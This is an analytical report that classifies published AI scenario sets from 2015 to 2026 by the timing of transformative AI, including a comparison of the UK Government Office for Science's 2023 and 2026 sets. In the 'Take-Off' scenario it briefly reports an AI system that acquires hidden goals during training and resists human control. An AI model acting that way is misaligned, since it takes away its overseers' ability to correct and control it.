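# Which Timeline Branches Published AI Scenario Sets Include, 2015 to 2026

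## What is a timeline branch, and how can one tell which branches a scenario set contains?

Since the mid-2010s, governments, research institutes, economists and consultancies have published scenarios for the future of artificial intelligence (AI), usually several at a time. In one scenario machines may take over most office work within five years, while in another the technology disappoints and people settle for modest tools. Civil servants use them to test policies, and companies use them to test investment plans.

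A scenario set is two or more alternative futures that one author or body publishes together. A scenario's timeline branch is the time at which transformative AI (roughly, AI that can do most human cognitive work) arrives in that scenario, if it arrives at all. Three scenarios in a set can have three different branches, or they can share one branch and differ in their politics. Users of a set with no late arrival get no practice in planning for one. Nobody appears to have published a count of the branches in the main AI scenario sets. Such a count needs fixed definitions, because authors date and name their scenarios in very different ways.

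### Scenarios and forecasts

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook for policy staff published by the UK's Government Office for Science, calls scenarios "compelling stories about a range of different possible futures". EFRAG, which drafts the European Union's sustainability reporting standards, has a stricter definition. Its glossary entry *Scenario* calls for coherent and consistent assumptions about the main driving forces, such as the rate of technological change, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

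A forecaster estimates what will probably happen, often as a number. Most forecasting models extend past trends. The modeller can vary an assumption such as economic growth to get high, middle and low results, but all three assume that the system works in the same way. The Government Office for Science warns that such models become less reliable over the longer term as the world changes. Scenario writers let the way the system works change too. The handbook illustrates this with a cone lying on its side. The centre line represents continued present trends, and the cone widens with distance from the present because more futures become plausible.

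Planners publish several scenarios at once because nobody knows which future will occur. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, surveyed methods for thinking about AI futures, from novels to role-play exercises. He concluded that none reliably predicts the future of AI, but that they can widen the range of futures people consider and so reduce surprises. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, argues that because leading experts disagree starkly about AI, a government should plan for several outcomes, much as an investor diversifies.

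A scenario set can hold only a few futures, so leaving some out is part of the method. When the Government Office for Science built its first AI set in 2023, it started from five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the office's second set, reports that the team removed the incoherent combinations, kept 13, and had experts vote for the final five. Including a future also doesn't mean that the team thinks it likely. The office put estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its 2026 work. A scenario set without likelihoods can't be scored as a forecast can once its date has passed, and it is usually fairer to criticize the set for lacking a future its users needed.

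### Transformative AI, AGI and the types of branch

Transformative AI is AI that either can do most human cognitive work or changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) estimates that output in advanced countries has grown about 20-fold since the Industrial Revolution. He expects AGI to end the industrial era, just as the Industrial Revolution ended the era before it.

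AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Korinek's 2023 article requires AI that can understand, learn and perform "any intellectual task a human being can perform". *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) starts with all tasks that humans can perform, then focuses on cognitive ones. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund, describes AGI in terms of deployment, when AI stops being a specialised tool and becomes a worker that a firm can place in a job. Under any of these definitions, a scenario that reaches AGI also reaches transformative AI, but a scenario can reach transformative AI without AGI because AI could do most cognitive work and still fail at the rest.

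The horizon of a set is the last year it describes. With that, the branch types are as follows.

| Branch | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Short | Transformative AI arrives within 10 years of writing |
| Medium | It arrives 11 to 25 years after writing |
| Long | It arrives more than 25 years after writing |
| No-arrival | It has not arrived by the horizon, whatever the reason |
| Slowdown (a kind of no-arrival) | AI keeps improving, but more slowly than the trend at the time of writing |
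| Strict stall (a kind of no-arrival) | The best AI systems soon stop improving much and stay near the level of the time of writing |

Some no-arrival branches are neither a slowdown nor a strict stall, because AI may improve at its usual pace and still fall short of the threshold in the last year described. A branch with slower progress is not a slowdown branch if transformative AI eventually arrives. For example, a story in which it arrives after 30 disappointing years is a long branch.

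### Coding a set, step by step

1. Record who wrote the set, so that governments, safety researchers and consultancies can be compared later.
2. Find out when the authors wrote it, which may be well before they published it. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* dates from 2023, but the office released it in April 2025. The earlier date governs the coding. An arrival in 2030 lies seven years from 2023, and "slower than the trend" means slower than the trend of 2023. If only a publication date is available, use it and note the substitution.
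3. Record the horizon.
4. For each scenario, copy out what the best AI can do in the final year. The 2026 set from the Government Office for Science makes this easy. In its slowest trajectory AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030, and in its fastest AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Where authors describe only jobs or growth, the coder has to infer the ability of the AI from those, and should mark the inference.
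5. Assign the branch. If AI has crossed the threshold, subtract the year of writing from the year of arrival. If it has not, compare its pace with the trend at the time of writing. Where the authors date only AGI, that date stands in for the arrival of transformative AI.

The last step takes judgement, because no number separates AI that improves slowly from AI that has stopped improving much, and two careful readers may classify the same scenario differently. The copied wording lets a second reader check the decision. Scenario titles are a poor guide. The Government Office for Science tells scenario writers not to give pleasant names to the futures they prefer, and a title can also mislead about the technology, as "Stalled Progress" does in the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026).

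### Hard cases

A single storyline is not a set, however detailed. Support for this rule comes from *Defining scenario* (2018), in which Spaniol and Rowland searched the scenario-planning literature back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They got 405 hits, kept 77 usable definitions and counted the words in them. From the most frequent words they built a composite definition, in which scenarios are plausible stories about the future that exist in sets and differ from one another in some meaningful way. This support is limited, because words about sets and differences made up only 80 of the 378 terms they analysed, the smallest of their three clusters, and they drew mainly on one school of planning. A lone story may well be a scenario in the everyday sense, but its author has not chosen among branches, so there is no choice to record.

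Two endings to one storyline make a set, because the reader gets two alternative futures. Each ending needs its own code, since a scenario's name may fit only one of them. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. The think tank describes one of them, "Plateau", as a scenario in which AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow uses. Data runs short, investment dries up, and a fictional company attempts one last giant training run. In the first ending, the run brings only modest gains and talk of an "AI winter" begins. In the second, the new system works reliably over long tasks, and rivals soon match it. Coding by the scenario's name alone would wrongly record this second ending as a stall.

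AI can become capable early in a scenario even if its adoption is slow. Barhoumi and colleagues describe an exercise in which about 50 participants worked through two futures. In one, regulation, skills gaps and public resistance slow the adoption of AI, while in the other it spreads quickly through the whole economy. Both groups had to assume the same technology, able to do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s. The two futures differ greatly for workers and banks, but both are short branches, so the set has no variety in timing. This is why meeting either half of the definition of transformative AI is enough. AI that can do most cognitive work counts as having arrived, even if firms are slow to buy it.

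A government-ordered halt is different from a technical stall. *First look* (Axios, 2026) reports on an essay that calls for an international deal to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), with a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. A scenario built on that plan would show capable AI being deliberately slowed, and might still be a short branch. If a treaty kept transformative AI from arriving before the horizon, the scenario would be coded as no-arrival, with policy as the recorded cause, and would not count as a strict stall. Rehearsing a treaty teaches planners about enforcement and what happens if someone breaks the agreement, but little about a world in which more money and computing power no longer produce better AI.

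A coder marks a scenario "undated" when neither the scenario nor its set gives an arrival year or a horizon. Guessing a date from the tone, or from what experts believed at the time, would replace the author's expectations with the coder's.

### What the horizon rules out

Let *w* be the year a scenario set was written, *H* its horizon year, and *a* the year transformative AI arrives. A set can show an arrival only if *a* ≤ *H*, so the longest wait it can show is *H* − *w*. A set written in 2026 that ends in 2030 can show a wait of at most four years, so it can include a short branch or no arrival, but not a medium or long branch. A set written in 2026 must run to at least 2037 to include a medium branch, and to at least 2052 to include a long one.

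This limit is common in recent work. The four scenarios in the OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), which range from "Progress Stalls" to "Progress Accelerates", end in 2030. The five scenarios that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026 end in the same year. The office's handbook recommends looking at least five years ahead, and generally 10 to 20.

A short horizon also limits what readers can infer from a no-arrival branch. A scenario in which AI is still below the threshold in 2030 is compatible with AI crossing it in 2031, in 2060 or never. Statisticians call such data right-censored, because observation stops before the event and gives only a minimum for the waiting time. A cautious scenario for 2030 is therefore not evidence that its authors took long timelines seriously.

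The same arithmetic determines which sets count towards an omission rate, the share of eligible sets that contain no branch of a given kind. A set that ends in 2030 is too short to contain a long branch, so it doesn't count towards the omission rate for long branches. But a short horizon doesn't explain the absence of a strict stall, because systems can stop improving within a year or two, which fits even in a four-year scenario.

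### A worked example: Korinek's three scenarios

Korinek published his set in the December 2023 issue of the International Monetary Fund's magazine. He wrote it for economic policymakers, who he thinks should test their tax systems, safety nets and financial rules against each scenario. The latest date in it is 20 years away, so its horizon is about 2043.

| Scenario | What the best AI can do | Arrival | Code |
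|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Automates a range of cognitive tasks, while displaced workers move to more productive jobs | None | No-arrival |
| Baseline | Performs all human work tasks | 20 years, about 2043 | Medium |
| Aggressive | The same | Five years, about 2028 | Short |

The difference comes from a disagreement about whether the tasks people can do have an upper limit of difficulty. If they have no limit, machines can keep improving forever and still leave harder tasks for people. If the human brain sets a limit, machines eventually reach it. Korinek and Suh turned this into a model in which the difficulty of the hardest task machines can do rises exponentially over time. In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, so the share left after *t* years is e^(−0.01*t*), or about 82% after 20 years and 37% after a century. The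 share never reaches zero, and output grows by about 2% a year. In the two AGI scenarios, the share reaches zero after 20 years or after five, and wages collapse shortly before that. Growth in the baseline AGI case settles at 18% a year.

The magazine article leaves open which branch business as usual belongs to, and the scenario has no date. In the model, AGI never arrives in finite time under this scenario, so it is a no-arrival branch at any horizon. Machines still advance exponentially, and people stay employed because of the supply of harder tasks, so it is not a slowdown.

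The medium code is the least certain of the three. In Korinek's 20-year scenario, AI advances gradually, so it could do most cognitive work well before it can do all of it. If that happened before 2034, the branch would be short by the definition of transformative AI. But Korinek dates only AGI, so the coding uses that date. His two dates are also not fully independent, because Korinek and Suh chose them to span a single estimate of 5 to 20 years, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023 "without much confidence".

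Korinek assigned only loose likelihoods. He called himself highly uncertain and gave each of his three scenarios a probability of more than 10%, without ranking them. Because the scenarios are mutually exclusive, none can have a probability above 80%. *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024), a lecture given in Vienna in October 2024, presented the same set with the same 10% floor but put the fast scenario at three to five years, which is still in the short branch. In the article, "five years" had meant late 2028, whereas the lecture's range ran from late 2027 to late 2029. The date of writing therefore has to be recorded before two sets are compared.

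None of the three scenarios in the set is a strict stall. AI keeps improving in all of them, including business as usual, although Korinek mentions in the article that progress "may eventually plateau". The fourth scenario, which Korinek and Suh added in March 2024, is not a strict stall either. In it, automation takes over a large share of tasks within a few years and wages collapse, then recover from about the ninth year because a long tail of difficult tasks remains. AGI does not arrive, but AI that had automated cognitive jobs on that scale would probably count as transformative, which would make this a short-timeline branch.

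## Which branches did AI scenario sets include from 2015 to 2022?

Between 2015 and 2022, consultancies and think tanks wrote scenarios about what automation would do to jobs, while other writers explored what would happen once machines became as capable as people. In a partial test on five sets from 2016 to 2019, only two fully fit a simple division between these subjects. Under that division, sets about work would vary the speed of automation and never date AGI, while sets about advanced AI would assume AGI arrives and vary what comes next.

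Four of the five are about work:

- PwC's *Workforce of the future* describes four worlds of work in 2030. The consultancy published it in 2017.
- The World Economic Forum's *Eight Futures of Work* (2018), a joint project with the Boston Consulting Group, also looks ahead to 2030.
- Dellot, Mason and Wallace-Stephens (2019), in *The Four Futures of Work*, cover the UK labour market in 2035. They wrote for the RSA, a British charity.
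- The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018) offers three scenarios from an international think tank.

The fifth set is about AI itself. In *The forthcoming Artificial Intelligence (AI) revolution*, the forecaster Makridakis (2017) sorted published opinion into four views and called them scenarios. This one set can't represent the whole literature on AI's future, so a fuller test would add the aftermath scenarios in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest (2022) and some defence work, such as RAND's 2018 study of AI and nuclear war. The five sets are also weak evidence about 2020 to 2022, because none dates from those years.

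| Set | Written | Horizon | What varies | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | 2017 | 2030 | Individual or collective values, large or small firms | Four no-arrival |
| World Economic Forum | 2018 | 2030 | Speed of technology, learning, movement of workers | Six no-arrival, two possible arrivals by 2030 |
| Dellot and colleagues | 2019 | 2035 | Technology, the economy, public attitudes, union strength | One strict stall, one slowdown, one other no-arrival, one possible arrival by 2035 |
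| The Millennium Project | 2016 | 2050 | How well societies prepare | One medium, two arrivals without a clear year |
| Makridakis | 2017 | 2037 | Whether human-level AI is possible, and whether it is good for people | Two medium, one unclear, one no-arrival |

This report uses the year of publication as a proxy for the year of writing, except for the Millennium Project, whose scenarios existed in draft by 2016. Many of the codes are inferences from passages about jobs.

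### Two sets that end in 2030

PwC's four worlds differ in whether societies put the individual or the group first, and whether large companies keep growing or give way to small ones. In the Red World, small firms innovate faster than regulators can react. In the Blue World, some corporations become more powerful than nation states, and staff take drugs that improve their concentration. In the Green World, companies make strong social and environmental commitments, while tens of millions of people join "Stop the Bots" marches against job losses. In the Yellow World, workers form guilds, and shoppers look for a "Made by Me" mark certifying that no machine helped make the product.

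The speed of AI progress does not vary between these worlds. PwC wrote that automation is part of all four, and that the outcome depends less on innovation than on how people decide to use it. The axes came from a 2007 project with the James Martin Institute at Oxford, before the rise of deep learning, the method behind most recent AI. The team had three worlds then and later split one into Red and Yellow.

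The team described three levels of AI: assisted intelligence, such as satellite navigation; augmented intelligence, which lets people do things they otherwise couldn't; and autonomous intelligence, in which machines act on their own and eventually take over decisions. It placed autonomous intelligence in an undated "future", though parts of it appear by 2030. In the Yellow World, for example, a taxi company adds a "human driver please" option to its app. But employers in every world still struggle to find and keep the people they need, so all four are no-arrival branches. None is a slowdown or a stall, because AI progress never falls below its trend.

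The World Economic Forum combined three variables with two settings each: technological change (steady or accelerated), learning (slow or fast) and the movement of workers (low or high). This gives eight scenarios, four for each speed of technological change. With steady change, machines take over manual and routine tasks but don't affect most medium- and high-skilled jobs. With accelerated change, they can also do non-routine tasks.

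The forum defined steady change as the current pace or slower, so the same four scenarios cover both a continued trend and a slowdown. All four count as no-arrival branches, but none counts as a slowdown branch because none is devoted to slower progress.

The four accelerated scenarios are harder to code. Machines have the same abilities in each, but the outcome depends on how quickly people learn. In "Productive Locals" and "Agile Adapters" they learn quickly, and employers want them to work alongside the machines. In "Robot Replacement" and "Polarized World" they learn slowly. Firms can't find the skills they need, so they automate further, until machines begin to do most of the world's production and distribution. These two scenarios would count as arrivals, because that would arguably change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They would be short branches if the change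 came by 2028 and medium ones if it came in 2029 or 2030, but the forum gave no year. A stricter coder could mark all eight scenarios as no-arrival, because the forum never stated that machines could do most cognitive work.

The World Economic Forum also expected several of its scenarios to happen at once, in different countries and industries. This is plausible for the adoption of technology, which spreads unevenly, but less so for the first appearance of transformative AI, which can happen only once. The forum's speed variable covers both invention and adoption, but its scenarios are mostly about adoption.

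### A stall in a set about jobs

Of the five sets, only the one by Dellot and colleagues contains a strict stall. They distrusted forecasts that put a single number on the jobs at risk from automation. With the engineering and design firm Arup, they listed 14 uncertainties, including the economy, access to labour, union strength and machine learning, and gave each three settings. That allows about 4.8 million combinations (3^14). They drafted 12 scenarios and kept four.

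The scenarios could not include AGI because none of their three settings for machine learning amounts to it. At the lowest setting, machine learning improves modestly and helps with repetitive tasks. At the middle setting, it can do or assist with work that needs creativity, communication or empathy. At the highest, machines gain enough spatial awareness for physical jobs such as social care. In the foreword, Matthew Taylor, the RSA's chief executive, set aside whatever "futurists may speculate about the singularity", the supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes ours and change becomes uncontrollable.

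AI progress stalls in the "Precision Economy" scenario because deep learning reaches an impasse early in the 2020s and other approaches fail too. Developers abandon fully autonomous vehicles after they miss safety standards, and robots stay in factories and other predictable places. The economy still changes in ways planners would need to prepare for, because firms install billions of cheap sensors and use existing software to analyse the data. Employers track and rate their staff, gig work spreads to healthcare and retail, and average working hours fall to 25 a week. People in creative or caring jobs keep most of their tasks.

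Dellot and colleagues drew on doubts about AI at the time. The scientist Gary Marcus had argued that deep learning systems lacked ways to represent cause and effect. When researchers added a small elephant to a picture of a living room, an image-recognition system began to mislabel the other objects. McKinsey had estimated that such systems needed about 5,000 labelled examples per category for acceptable performance and as many as 10 million to match people. But new designs, such as capsule networks, showed promise for learning from less data. The team did not predict whether AI would overcome these limits, and its scenario set allows for both outcomes.

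Coding the Precision Economy as a strict stall takes some judgement. The code depends on the best AI systems, and in the main description the authors write that machine learning has seen few significant improvements. In their recap they write that technology advances "at a steady pace", which sounds like a continued trend, but the recap is about technology in general, including sensors and blockchain.

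The "Exodus Economy" is a slowdown with an economic cause. After a crash on the scale of 2008, funding for innovation dries up and wages stagnate, so firms have little reason to automate. They still rent machine learning software, which is cheap, but avoid robots and drones. The scenario mostly describes what British firms can afford, so it is less clear how far AI research itself slows.

Technology advances quickly in the remaining two scenarios. In the "Big Tech Economy", machines displace office and manual workers, and people work 20 hours a week on average. This could count as transformative AI by 2035, but the scenario has no stated year of arrival, so the branch could be short or medium. In the "Empathy Economy", breakthroughs also come every year, but technology companies work with unions and the public to keep automation modest. It includes driverless vehicles on dedicated motorway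 lanes and shops without cashiers, but not most cognitive work, so the scenario is a no-arrival branch.

### A work set with AGI in it

The Millennium Project's scenarios are about work, but they include the arrival of AGI. In the first, "It's Complicated", a "Great Brain Race" during the 2020s leads to AGI in the 2030s. The think tank describes AGI as a general ability to learn, reason and adapt, "somewhat like human general intelligence". By the middle of the 2030s, it can learn almost anything much faster than people. Training programmes can't keep up, and unemployment rises.

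The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Tech 2050 Global Scenarios* (2016) is an earlier draft of these scenarios. The 2030s were 14 to 23 years away in 2016 and 12 to 21 years away in 2018, so the first scenario is a medium branch from either date.

In the second scenario, "Political/Economic Turmoil", developers cooperate too little on safeguards for AGI. Politicians also fail to prepare for heavy job losses, which begin in the late 2020s. In the third, "If Humans Were Free", governments anticipate the effects of AGI and work out how to phase in a basic income, while artists and entertainers help people to find purpose outside employment. The main difference between the scenarios is therefore how well people prepare. The project's figures for the world's workforce of 6 billion in 2050 give an idea of how much it thought preparation mattered:

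| Workers in 2050 | It's Complicated | Political/Economic Turmoil |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Self-employed | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| In the informal economy | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Unemployed or between jobs | 1 billion | 2 billion |

In the first scenario, more people have work in 2050 than in the early 21st century, despite AGI. The Millennium Project gives two main reasons. Unions and some entrepreneurs push for machines that assist workers instead of replacing them. Unemployment also limits automation, because people without jobs can't buy much of what the machines produce. Korinek's later AGI scenarios would give an employment ministry very different problems, because in them machines perform every task and wages collapse.

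According to Erwin in *Additional Reading*, the study included nine online expert surveys and more than 450 participants from over 50 countries. The Millennium Project also reports 30 national workshops in 20 countries, which produced strategies for addressing the issues in the scenarios. Avin, however, knew of no participatory workshops on the long-term future of AI, only nearer-term ones on subjects such as autonomous driving. He may have written before the Millennium workshops, or may not have known about a study focused on work. He acknowledged that his region, language and discipline strongly influenced his choice of examples.

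### Four views of advanced AI

Makridakis began with a question that takes arrival for granted. What will people do when computers and robots can perform practically all human tasks as well or better, and much more cheaply? He thought that machines would probably reach or approach human intelligence within 20 years, and his timeline of inventions puts human-level machines in "203?". He then described four answers:

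- **Optimists**, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expect robots to do all the work and leave people free to choose how they spend their time. Kurzweil predicted human-level computers around 2029, which was 12 years away, so this is a medium branch.
- **Pessimists**, such as the computer scientist Bill Joy, expect people to hand their important decisions to machines and become dependent on them. They accept that capable machines are coming. With the article's own date in the 2030s, this is also a medium branch.
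- **Pragmatists**, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, expect regulation to keep AI under control. They want people to use AI to extend their own abilities and so stay "a step ahead" of it. It is unclear whether machines ever match people in this view.
- **Doubters** don't believe that human-level AI is possible, which makes theirs a no-arrival branch.

One of the doubters, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, argued that nobody could capture human expertise in formal rules because the mind is nothing like a computer. He pointed to failed predictions, including one from 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. More recent doubters argued that no algorithm could be creative because creativity means breaking rules. Makridakis replied that the older criticism might have been valid in the 20th century but no longer held, since a computer had beaten the world chess champion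 in 1997 and self-driving vehicles and robot nurses already existed. He did not directly answer the argument about creativity.

The doubters' view allows AI to improve for decades as long as it never matches people, so it is not a strict stall. Makridakis also didn't describe what 2037 would look like if the doubters were right, which makes their view less useful to a planner than the Precision Economy. Makridakis's follow-up article, *Forecasting the Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI), Part 2 of 4* (2018), divided "predictors" into the same four categories. These categories are closer to sides in a debate than to the plausible stories that most definitions of a scenario require, so this is a borderline set.

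None of the four sides expects AGI to arrive late, although Makridakis reported surveys in which many experts did. At a 2009 AGI conference, 18 of 60 participants expected it in 2050 or later. In a 2016 survey by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, 67.5% of 80 respondents put superintelligence more than 25 years away, and another 25% answered "never". Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, so Etzioni's figures don't directly show when respondents expected AGI. Still, there was enough support for a fifth view, that machines would match people but not for another generation or two.

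### Does the division hold?

The work sets from the World Economic Forum and from Dellot and colleagues fit the pattern, since they varied the speed of technology and gave no date for AGI. PwC's set also left AGI out, but kept the speed the same. The Millennium Project's work set does not fit, because it dated AGI and varied how people responded, as expected of an advanced-AI set. Makridakis's advanced-AI set fits only in part, because such sets are expected to assume that advanced AI arrives, and his doubters reject that assumption.

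Calling the Millennium study an advanced-AI set would preserve the division, but if a work set changes category whenever it includes AGI, the claim that work sets never date AGI becomes true by definition. The label does have some support, since Kuusi and Heinonen (2022), in *Scenarios From Artificial Narrow Intelligence to Artificial General Intelligence*, write that the study's focus on the technology side is the potential effects of AI.

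Among these five sets, the time horizon predicts whether a set includes AGI better than the subject does. The three that end by 2035 leave AGI out, and the two that run to 2037 or later include it. Expert opinion at the time may explain this. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which Makridakis cites, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, so a team writing about 2030 could treat AGI as unlikely. But the median respondent also gave a 10% chance of it by 2022, and scenario planners are supposed to consider unlikely futures with large effects. Five sets are too few to establish the link between horizon and AGI, and a single AGI scenario for 2030 would weaken it.

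No set dates transformative AI within 10 years of writing. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is the closest, two years past the limit, and the undated scenarios from the World Economic Forum and from Dellot and colleagues might qualify on a generous reading. No set dates an arrival more than 25 years ahead either, though only The Millennium Project's horizon extended that far. The dates given for human-level AI range from 2029 to the end of the 2030s. Four of the five sets include no-arrival branches, usually because they leave out human-level AI. Only Dellot and colleagues described how AI research might run into trouble and what the economy would look like afterwards.

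## How did the UK Government Office for Science change its branches between 2023 and 2026?

The Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers and civil servants, wrote one set of five AI scenarios in 2023 and another in 2026. Both sets end in 2030, and the office used nearly the same method for each. They are therefore better evidence of changing views than, say, the scenarios from PwC and the Millennium Project, which differ in subject and horizon as well as date.

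AI progress slows in two of the five scenarios from 2026, up from one in 2023, but the AI in the newer slow scenarios is far more capable. AI that improves at its usual pace now becomes transformative by 2030, which it did not do in the 2023 set.

### How the office built its scenarios

The first set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), groups 27 uncertainties into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each of the five, it describes two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low extreme for capability, generative AI improves gradually and only responds to requests, under human oversight. At the high extreme, developers have built an "initial AGI" that can improve itself, set its own goals and act in the physical world without human input.

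The team narrowed down the 32 possible combinations of these outcomes by checking how well each outcome fitted with every other. For example, experts thought that very capable AI fitted best with a few big companies controlling access, since it would probably need huge amounts of data and computing power. This left 13 combinations, and the expert vote then helped the team pick five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting".

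Capability is low in half of the 32 combinations, so the starting point didn't favour fast progress. The mix of fast and slow scenarios came from the later steps, when people judged what was plausible and worth exploring. When the team wrote up the five scenarios, it replaced the extremes with scores from 1 to 5.

The office did its research between April and September 2023, working quickly to have the scenarios ready for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. It acknowledged that it may have missed some evidence or perspectives as a result. In October 2023 it published short versions of the scenarios in *Future risks of frontier AI* and said the full report would follow "shortly". The full report, dated January 2024, did not appear until April 2025.

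For the 2026 set, the office worked with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and with the UK's technology ministry. The team kept the old uncertainties but separated job losses from the use of AI, bringing the total to six. It also moved limits on data and computing power from the uncertainty about ownership to the one about capability. The office describes the elimination and the vote only for the original set. For the update, the team rewrote the evidence and all five scenarios, then tested them in workshops and through peer review. The comparison between the two sets is close but not perfect, because some differences may reflect the new partners and reviewers.

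### The 2023 set

| Scenario | Capability score | The best AI in 2030 | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Autonomous agents plan and complete long, complex tasks | Short |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Narrow systems automate work in many fields, including some physical work | No-arrival (borderline) |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Moderately better systems produce text and video that pass for human work | No-arrival |
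| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | A system sold as AGI completes almost any task without specific training | Short |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Systems still make factual errors and struggle with multi-step tasks | Slowdown |

Knife's Edge is the easiest of these to code because a big technology company claims to have built AGI as 2030 approaches, and the evidence seems to support the claim. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open source developers combine several narrower systems into agents that can do "a wide range" of cognitive tasks. That may not mean most tasks, so the short code relies on the scenario's score of 5, the level of an initial AGI.

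AI Disrupts the Workforce is, on balance, a no-arrival branch, though a coder who gave more weight to the economic disruption might call it short. Its AI systems automate many office and manual jobs, and unemployment rises. But the systems are fairly narrow, and the most extreme effects are confined to some sectors, such as accounting, IT and transport. People also worry less about AGI than they did in the early 2020s.

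In AI Disappoints, persistent problems with accuracy and a shortage of good data slow progress. Several high-profile systems launch late, and in 2025 investors pull out so fast that they cause a brief financial crisis. They move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing, though many AI researchers believe they could fix the remaining problems if they had the funding. By 2030 AI writes better text, but people can't rely on it where facts matter. It struggles with complex reasoning and high-quality video, and usually needs close supervision. Most of the AI in use is simple machine learning, which companies tend not to advertise as AI. Productivity rises only slightly, and most jobs stay the same.

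This is close to a strict stall, because the most advanced AI in 2030 is "only just moving beyond" advanced generative AI, which was already the leading kind in 2023. But some organisations have managed to put semi-autonomous agents to work, whereas in 2023 AutoGPT, an early attempt at such an agent, often got stuck in a loop. The Government Office for Science also wrote that AI had improved "somewhat", but more slowly than many expected. Progress slower than expected isn't quite the same as progress slower than the trend, but a score of 1 and repeated references to slow development make slowdown the better code.

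The office tested the five scenarios with 32 members of the public, who each attended two workshops. Participants liked AI Disappoints best because it avoided the main dangers of the others, but they disagreed about whether it was plausible. Some thought it realistic because earlier technologies had failed to live up to the hype, while others expected society to keep pushing for the next big thing. The sample was small, and the preference for the mildest scenario is unsurprising because the office had deliberately left out mostly favourable futures.

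### The 2026 set

The Government Office for Science sorted its newer scenarios by whether AI progress had slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Scenarios | Capability score | The best AI in 2030 | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | 1 | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slowdown |
| Continued | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | 3 | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Short |
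| Taken off | Take-Off | 5 | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Short |

Even in the scenario where progress slows, AI in 2030 beats human experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and cybersecurity. It writes nearly all code and completes tasks in those fields that would take an experienced person days. On clearly defined tasks, it is about as good as a competent human assistant. But it rarely produces new insights, struggles with open-ended work and doesn't retain new skills well. People are still better at strategy, negotiation and sensitive judgements. AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it.

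The two slow scenarios differ in their causes and effects. In Slow Burn, developers run short of computing power and specialised data, and the current designs reach their limits. Organisations give AI little autonomy, so the economy gains little. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, nearly catch up with the leading companies. Businesses adopt these cheaper models more deeply and lay off many junior staff, while criminals use them for cyberattacks.

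If progress continues, AI can automate most tasks that a remote worker could perform. It writes all code and can pursue a goal through work that would take an experienced person a month or more. Agents email colleagues, keep a consistent identity and maintain working relationships. They also do a large share of AI research, though shortages of computing power and data reduce the gains. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are both short branches, but in Augmented Growth people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable, while in Transformation Economy companies replace so many staff that unemployment reaches the level of a recession.

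In Take-Off, automated AI research produces rapid rounds of self-improvement, and decades of scientific progress happen within years. AI learns continuously and can pursue goals over any length of time. The leading system has also acquired hidden goals during training that lead it to resist human control. The most advanced AI appears from 2029 in Take-Off and Transformation Economy and by 2030 in Augmented Growth, all within about four years of when the scenarios were written.

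### More slow scenarios, but more capable AI in them

In an annex to the newer report, the Government Office for Science matches each scenario with the most similar 2023 scenario and explains the main changes. Slow Burn replaced AI Disappoints because the office thought AI was "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", even if the most advanced capabilities took longer to arrive. Companies could still find new ways to build existing AI into their products. The office also lowered the adoption score from 2 to 1, and called 1 the lowest plausible level for 2030. People still use AI widely at that level, because so many already do.

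Open Frontier replaced Wild West. The office cut the capability score from 3 to 1 so that the scenario would represent a slowdown instead of a continuation, which gave the set a second slow scenario. The change also brought the set closer to the view of experts the office consulted in 2023, who thought slow progress fitted best with open access and weaker safety. If the big laboratories run out of breakthroughs, smaller developers can catch up, and a large variety of systems is harder to regulate. Open Frontier has open access and weaker safety, whereas AI Disappoints had tightly controlled access and fairly good safety.

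The average capability score fell from 3.6 in the 2023 set to 2.6 in the 2026 set, but this does not mean that the office described weaker AI. The scores measure progress from the time of writing, so the same number stands for better AI in the later set. Even the lowest capability score in 2026 means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". Open Frontier, from 2026, scores two points lower than Wild West, from 2023, but describes better AI. In Wild West, AI clones voices and writes text that passes for human work, and some programmers lose their jobs. In Open Frontier, AI outperforms expert programmers and writes nearly all code.

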